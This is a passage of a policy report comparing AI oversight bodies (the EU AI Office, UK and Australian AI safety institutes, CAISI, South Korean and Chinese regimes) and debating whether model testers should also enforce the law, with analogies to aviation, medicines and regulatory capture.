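After a test, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company doesn't comply, *Article 101* lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's main rules, ignoring a demand for documents and refusing access to a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

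The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). That equals about 11 days of a company's revenue (0.03 × 365), which a developer in a close race might be willing to pay. Losing the European market would cost more. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year's ban would cost it up to 20% of turnover, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

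Fines are also slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The July regulation therefore provides interim measures for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

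### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's only known formal action so far has been to request information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

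The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that the requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation. The requests show that the office will use its powers on many companies at once, but asking for overdue paperwork takes much less resolve than restricting a popular model.

Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. Under that Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. By that standard, a fine from the AI Office before August 2027 would be quick.

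Most leading developers have made the office's job easier by signing a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed but must still obey the Act, and Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

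Political pressure from the US may make the Commission cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Most companies that make frontier models are American, so a serious case under the AI Act would probably bring a similar threat.

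Staffing also constrains the office. It had around 85 people about six months before the rules on general-purpose models took effect, according to European Business Review. By 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, so the number may depend on who is counted.

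Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had difficulty filling senior posts, including head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, although it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and the office can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the number now in the safety unit.

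### National laws in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report to the ministry on how they do so. The ministry can demand documents, send investigators and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

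A company that ignores an order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about US$20,000), which a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion earns in roughly half a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine alone would not make a large foreign developer comply, though an order from the ministry could still damage a company's reputation with Korean customers.

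The Korean ministry can leave some of the technical work to an AI safety institute, which South Korea opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research centre. The act gives the institute a legal footing. South Korea is therefore already a working example of what Australia plans, a regulator supported by a technical institute, though its penalties are much weaker than those Australia has promised.

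China imposes stricter requirements before a product launches than South Korea or the EU does. Since August 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment is a precedent for compulsory testing, but it focuses heavily on banned political content, which makes it a poor guide to what the tests should cover.

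### Six bodies side by side

In the table, "none in statute" means that a government created the body by administrative decision and could close it the same way. The resource figures measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | Legal basis | Mandate | Access to models | Power to halt | Penalties | Role over data centres | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
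| Australia's Office of AI | None in statute | Coordinate ministries and the design of the AI standards | None | None | None | Helps design the standards but can't enforce them | A head and one assistant secretary in August 2026; no published budget |
| Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) | None in statute | Test models and advise agencies and regulators | By consent | None | None | None | A$29.9 million to set it up |
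| Australia's frontier AI regulator (**proposed**) | **Proposed:** the AI standards legislation | **Proposed:** enforce six duties on frontier AI companies | **Proposed:** companies must allow independent evaluation | None announced | **Proposed:** "significant", with no figure yet | None announced | None announced |
| UK AISI | None in statute | Test frontier models and research their risks | By consent | None | None | None | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
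| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None in statute | Test models and write voluntary guidance | By consent | None | None | None | About US$15 million in 2026; probably a few dozen staff |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models and some AI systems; promote AI | Compulsory for models on the EU market; disputed before release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only the security of infrastructure behind systemic-risk models | Over 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit |

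The Australian AISI, UK AISI and CAISI are counterparts, since all three are technical bodies that test models by consent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) also describes the UK AISI as the Australian institute's equivalent.

Australia's Office of AI coordinates policy for the head of government. Its closest counterparts abroad are the AI taskforce that reports to Britain's prime minister and Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Despite the similar name, it does different work from the EU AI Office, which enforces a law, while the Australian office has a few officials who help write one. Whether Australia tests frontier models as well as Britain does depends on the AISI's staff and access, not on the Office of AI.

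The regulator that Australia proposed in November would be the closest equivalent to the EU AI Office. Its six duties overlap with much of the EU's rules for systemic-risk models, including risk management, security, evaluation and incident reports. The EU has its testers and enforcers in one office. Australia's AISI, however, would stay in the industry department, separate from the regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In the joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers promised only that the two would work together. The law will have to specify whose request a developer must obey, because the AISI has no power to demand a model and the regulator may have nobody able to test one.

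The EU body has the most legal power but not the most testers. UK AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the EU's entire safety unit, but it can't compel anyone.

No body in the table oversees both data centres and models in full. The EU AI Office comes closest, because developers of systemic-risk models must protect the physical infrastructure the models depend on, and officials testing a model can ask for access to the computers that host it. The Office has no authority over a site's water use or grid connection. The Commission as a whole regulates both data centres and models, but under separate laws. South Korea's act also mentions AI data centres, mainly to encourage companies to build them.

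Australia could go further than any of these if it made one regulator responsible for all its AI standards. So far the government has proposed a regulator only for frontier AI companies. Agencies with the relevant expertise already oversee power and water, so combining data centre regulation with AI oversight would be most useful at the few sites that train frontier models. An inspector checking the building's security at those sites could also compare the developer's training reports with what the computers have been doing.

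### If a developer refuses to hand over a model

In a hypothetical case, an American company plans to launch a frontier model worldwide in four weeks. Each of the six bodies wants it tested first, and the company refuses.

**Australia's Office of AI** would have no right to ask for the model and no testers to send. It could warn the prime minister, who might raise the matter with the company's chief executive. If the company also wanted help with an Australian data centre, that could influence its decision, but nothing would oblige it to change its mind.

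The Australian AISI, UK AISI and CAISI would be in nearly the same position. They could ask again, alert their security agencies and wait. After the launch, they could test the public version, with all its safeguards, as ordinary customers, but by then criminals could be using it too. UK AISI has already faced a similar situation with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic faced no penalty.

CAISI differs from the other bodies only in being part of the Commerce Department, which can impose export controls. A developer that refused a CAISI test might worry that the department would use those controls against it, as it did against Anthropic in June.

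**Australia's proposed regulator** might be able to punish the refusal, depending on how parliament words the duty. The government has said that companies must "allow independent evaluation of their models" but not when. If the duty starts once a model is on sale in Australia, the company could lawfully refuse until launch day. If it starts earlier, the refusal would be an offence, but the company could still launch on schedule and accept the penalty. Piper Alderman found no start date or threshold in the announcement, so parliament could still add a rule that a company can't release a model it has refused to let anyone test.

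**The EU AI Office** is the hardest body to compare because it is unclear whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. But Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act contains a clause, unchanged by the recent amendments, that exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The company's lawyers would argue that the Commission can't demand access before then.

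The Commission could point out that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act evidently gives it some role before release. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that ran an unreleased agent on live websites, as OpenAI did in June, might lose that protection.

Officials can keep a model off the market in an emergency only if there are signs that the company has broken the Act. If the company is entitled to refuse access before launch, refusing isn't a breach, and officials would need to find another one, such as a failure to notify. The Court of Justice would probably have to settle whether the company can refuse, and that would take far longer than four weeks.

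Once the model is on sale in the EU, the Commission's authority is no longer in dispute. It could set a short deadline for access, start the process of fining the company if it still refused, and have the model withdrawn if the risk was serious enough. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights the company has published.

The company can also avoid the EU's powers altogether by not launching there. Even with its powers in force, the Commission would then have to rely on the company's goodwill, as European officials did in the spring of 2026 when Anthropic offered the EU's cyber security agency access to Mythos.

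## Should the body that tests models also enforce the law?

The EU AI Office both tests models and enforces the law, while Australia's government and Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to split those jobs between an institute and a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI instead wants to turn UK AISI into a regulator that can enforce safety standards.

### The argument for separation

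The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper it wrote with people from industry, universities and civil society, makes the fullest case for a split. It wanted Parliament to make UK AISI independent by law but not a regulator, because enforcement would cost the institute its position as a trusted technical body. Spelled out, the argument is roughly:

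1. Testers learn most when developers share freely.
2. Developers share less with a body that can punish them.
3. Another body can enforce the law using what the testers find.
4. So the testers should not be the enforcers.

Developers know things that an official wouldn't think to ask about. An engineer who has seen a model behave oddly on one kind of task can save the testers weeks by telling them where to look. Voluntary sharing matters most for these hints and explanations. It matters less for access to the model itself, because a law can require developers to hand over a copy, and that copy would be the same as one shared voluntarily.

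The argument for separating testing from enforcement is weaker if testers pass everything they learn to the enforcer, because developers then have as much reason to be guarded with the testers as with the enforcer.

### How good has voluntary access been?

Voluntary access has produced results. By April 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, and its findings had led to changes before launch, according to an answer from Narayan, the AI minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mint reports that De Zoete, the institute's director, attributes this to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

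But the institute's access to models has been incomplete and not always early. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* linked these three releases to the White House's request that American agencies see new models first. In July, Narayan had already told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain's access was "very tenuous".

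Outsiders can't tell what share of new models the institute sees, or for how long. In January 2026, the government received a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

The known refusals had nothing to do with fear of punishment, since UK AISI can't punish anyone. New powers might still do harm, but Britain would risk less by adopting them than the Tony Blair Institute's argument implies, because a body without powers can lose its access anyway.

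### Does the threat of punishment reduce candour?

The best evidence that people are less open with a body that can punish them comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems. It soon realised that people would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the scheme, removing names before it shares what it learns.

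Denmark changed the penalties instead. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for what they reported. They could still be penalised for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year.

Fear of punishment seems to silence people, but a legal duty to report need not. The Danish controllers became far more open under a compulsory system. For AI, this supports keeping the power to fine away from the testers, but not denying them a right to see the models.

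Candour is harder to protect among AI companies than among pilots. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a technical description of an incident could easily identify the developer. A company's lawyers also read every report before the company sends it, and the company may fear bad publicity or lawsuits more than a fine.

Europe will provide a more direct test. The Commission can now fine developers. If they voluntarily share less with its AI Office than with UK AISI, that would be evidence for separating testing from enforcement, although pressure from Washington could cause the same difference.

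### Aviation's separate investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress created it in 1967 alongside the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, mainly because investigators may need to blame the regulator. An FAA employee would find it awkward to conclude that a crash happened because the FAA had approved a bad design.

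The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses and take custody of wreckage. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they can't stop an investigation by refusing. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but allows courts to hear the underlying facts.

The aviation body that some supporters of separation cite has strong access but no power to punish. No AI safety institute that tests by consent has this combination, so UK AISI has much less legal power than the aviation body.

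The weakness of the American system is that the FAA can reject the board's advice. In 1988 a chemical fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely. The NTSB recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for holds of that type, and the FAA declined to require them, citing the cost. In May 1996 a fire in a similar hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The FAA required the systems two years later.

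The FAA adopts most of the board's recommendations, so the ValuJet case isn't typical. But it shows that a correct finding can go unused for years when the people who made it can't act on it.

AI changes too fast for an AI safety institute to follow the NTSB's timetable. The NTSB's major investigations often take one to two years, by which time a developer will have replaced the model several times. The board also usually starts with an accident, while an institute tries to find the danger before a launch. A recommendation about cargo holds still protects the next flight if it comes late, but one about a model may be useless if anyone can already download it.

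### The argument for combination

An enforcer without its own experts has to rely on other people's judgement, and often the only people who know enough work for the company it regulates. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and its own staff didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* similarly argues that the US government needs its own deep technical expertise to write and enforce export controls on AI.

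Relying on another agency for testing is safer than relying on the company, but it takes time and creates room for disagreement. Suppose testers think a model is 30% likely to help a novice make a nerve agent. The regulator's lawyers may want to know how confident the testers are, whether a better safeguard would change the answer, and how a judge would view the evidence. Lawyers and testers in a combined body could settle these questions in an afternoon, while two agencies might take a week, especially if each worries about being blamed.

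UK AISI's findings have some influence without formal powers, and Transformer reports that they feed into regulatory regimes. But in 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers and closer work with sector regulators.

Those regulators may be unable to act on a finding once they receive it. In a February 2026 transcript from the UK Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that three regulators had appeared before the human rights committee and none could approve or reject a new AI product. Narayan replied by pointing to UK AISI's early testing, but that doesn't settle what happens when the results are bad and the developer disagrees. Merging the testing body with a regulator would not fix this by itself, because neither has the power to stop a launch.

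### Medicines: one agency reviews and decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both judges the evidence on a new drug and decides whether it can go on sale. The manufacturer runs and pays for the trials. FDA scientists examine the data, often reanalysing it, and can ask for more.

The FDA's most famous success depended on this combination. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey could hold up the drug without persuading another agency to act, but she had to keep declaring the application incomplete, because a drug could then go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object within a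 set period. Congress changed the law in 1962 to require the FDA's approval.

The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power to its control of the market, because a company can't sell a new drug without the agency's permission. Most countries have no equivalent requirement for AI. Without one, giving testers the power to fine companies would reproduce only a small part of what makes the FDA effective.

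Giving one agency both roles also has a drawback, because the agency has to judge its own earlier decisions. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate that the office responsible for approving drugs also controlled the response to safety problems found later. An AI regulator that had cleared a model would be similarly tempted to play down an incident involving it.

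Giving both jobs to one body doesn't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve, which both examines banks and enforces rules on them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

The FDA's model would need large changes for AI. A standard FDA review takes about ten months after an initial check of the application. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, as UK AISI estimated in April 2026, they would grow almost sixfold in that time. The FDA also deals with hundreds of companies, so it can function despite a bad relationship with any one of them. An AI body that relied on the goodwill of five leading developers could lose access to a fifth of the frontier if it fell out with one.

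### Making a split work

If a country separates testing from enforcement, the law has to specify what the testers must pass on. The Tony Blair Institute wants UK AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators and the public, while respecting trade secrets. It points to Britain's National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office.

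A sensible rule might treat test results differently from what a developer volunteers. Testers would have to report any result that showed a serious danger. An engineer's voluntary account of a mistake would get more protection, along the lines of the limited-use rules that Australia is considering. Developers would then know in advance which conversations could lead to a penalty. Cases where an engineer's hint led testers to a dangerous result would be harder. The regulator would still have to be free to stop the launch, or companies could keep a dangerous model from being blocked by disclosing the danger themselves.

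The regulator also needs a deadline for responding to the testers' findings. American law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation, and to explain any refusal. For a model due to launch in ten days, the testers might have one day to report a serious finding and the regulator three days to decide whether to allow the launch. If it did, it would give written reasons, which it could publish once they would no longer help attackers. A deadline prevents the regulator from leaving a finding unanswered, though it can't guarantee a good decision.

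A regulator also needs enough experts of its own to understand what the testers send. Secondments of six months to a year would help testers learn what evidence stands up in court and lawyers learn which test results are solid. When the Tony Blair Institute published its paper, the government had allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI skills and £400 million to the testing institute until the end of the decade. Spending forty times as much on finding problems as on acting on them is a poor balance, even allowing for the cost of computing.

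Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that Congress should give America's testing agency a permanent legal basis and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Several American financial regulators already set their own salaries outside the normal civil service scale. But if only the testing agency could do this, it would probably draw the best people away from the regulator.

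### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. This can happen because officials depend on a company for information, hope to work there, or come to see its problems the way its staff do, and it rarely involves bribery.

The FAA and the FDA, two American agencies with power over products, have both been accused of being too close to the industries they regulate. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote it after the ValuJet crash. The FDA gets about two-thirds of the budget for its human drugs programme from industry fees. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although ten of eleven outside advisers had rejected the main evidence that it worked. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with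 the manufacturer.

A testing institute without legal powers can be easier to capture than a regulator, because it needs the companies' consent to test each new model. No one has shown that UK AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure to please the companies without making the institute an enforcer.

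Movement of staff between the testing body and AI developers creates a conflict of interest whether or not that body also enforces the law. UK AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests, and those companies are the obvious next employers for anyone who leaves, although Mint reports that many of the institute's staff want more government intervention. Long bans on working for a developer afterwards would reduce the conflict but could also deter the people the institute most needs. Shorter bans, with a rule that nobody tests a recent employer's models, seem more practical.

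Senior appointments need the same care. In September 2026 Onwurah asked the British government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before agreeing that Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, but her questions about access to commercially valuable information would matter more for a body that sees unreleased models.

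Industry funding would give companies another way to capture the body that tests them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that pay for their own evaluations with the bond issuers who paid for their credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It also examines FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time. A levy that the government collects and parliament allocates would be safer than fees that companies pay directly to their tester.

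Companies can also capture a regulator by shaping its rules. OpenAI supports mandatory safety requirements for the largest developers, and TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative* points out that rich companies can pay for expensive tests more easily than their rivals can. That isn't a reason to reject the requirements, but if the leading developers supply most of the technical advice on what a test should involve, they may end up with one that suits their own models and that a smaller competitor can't afford.

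Separating testing from enforcement makes some of these problems easier to spot. An independent tester can say publicly that the regulator ignored a warning, as the NTSB did when it listed the FAA's inaction among the causes of the ValuJet crash. That works only if the tester can publish without the regulator's permission and the two bodies don't both answer to a minister who would prefer them to keep quiet.
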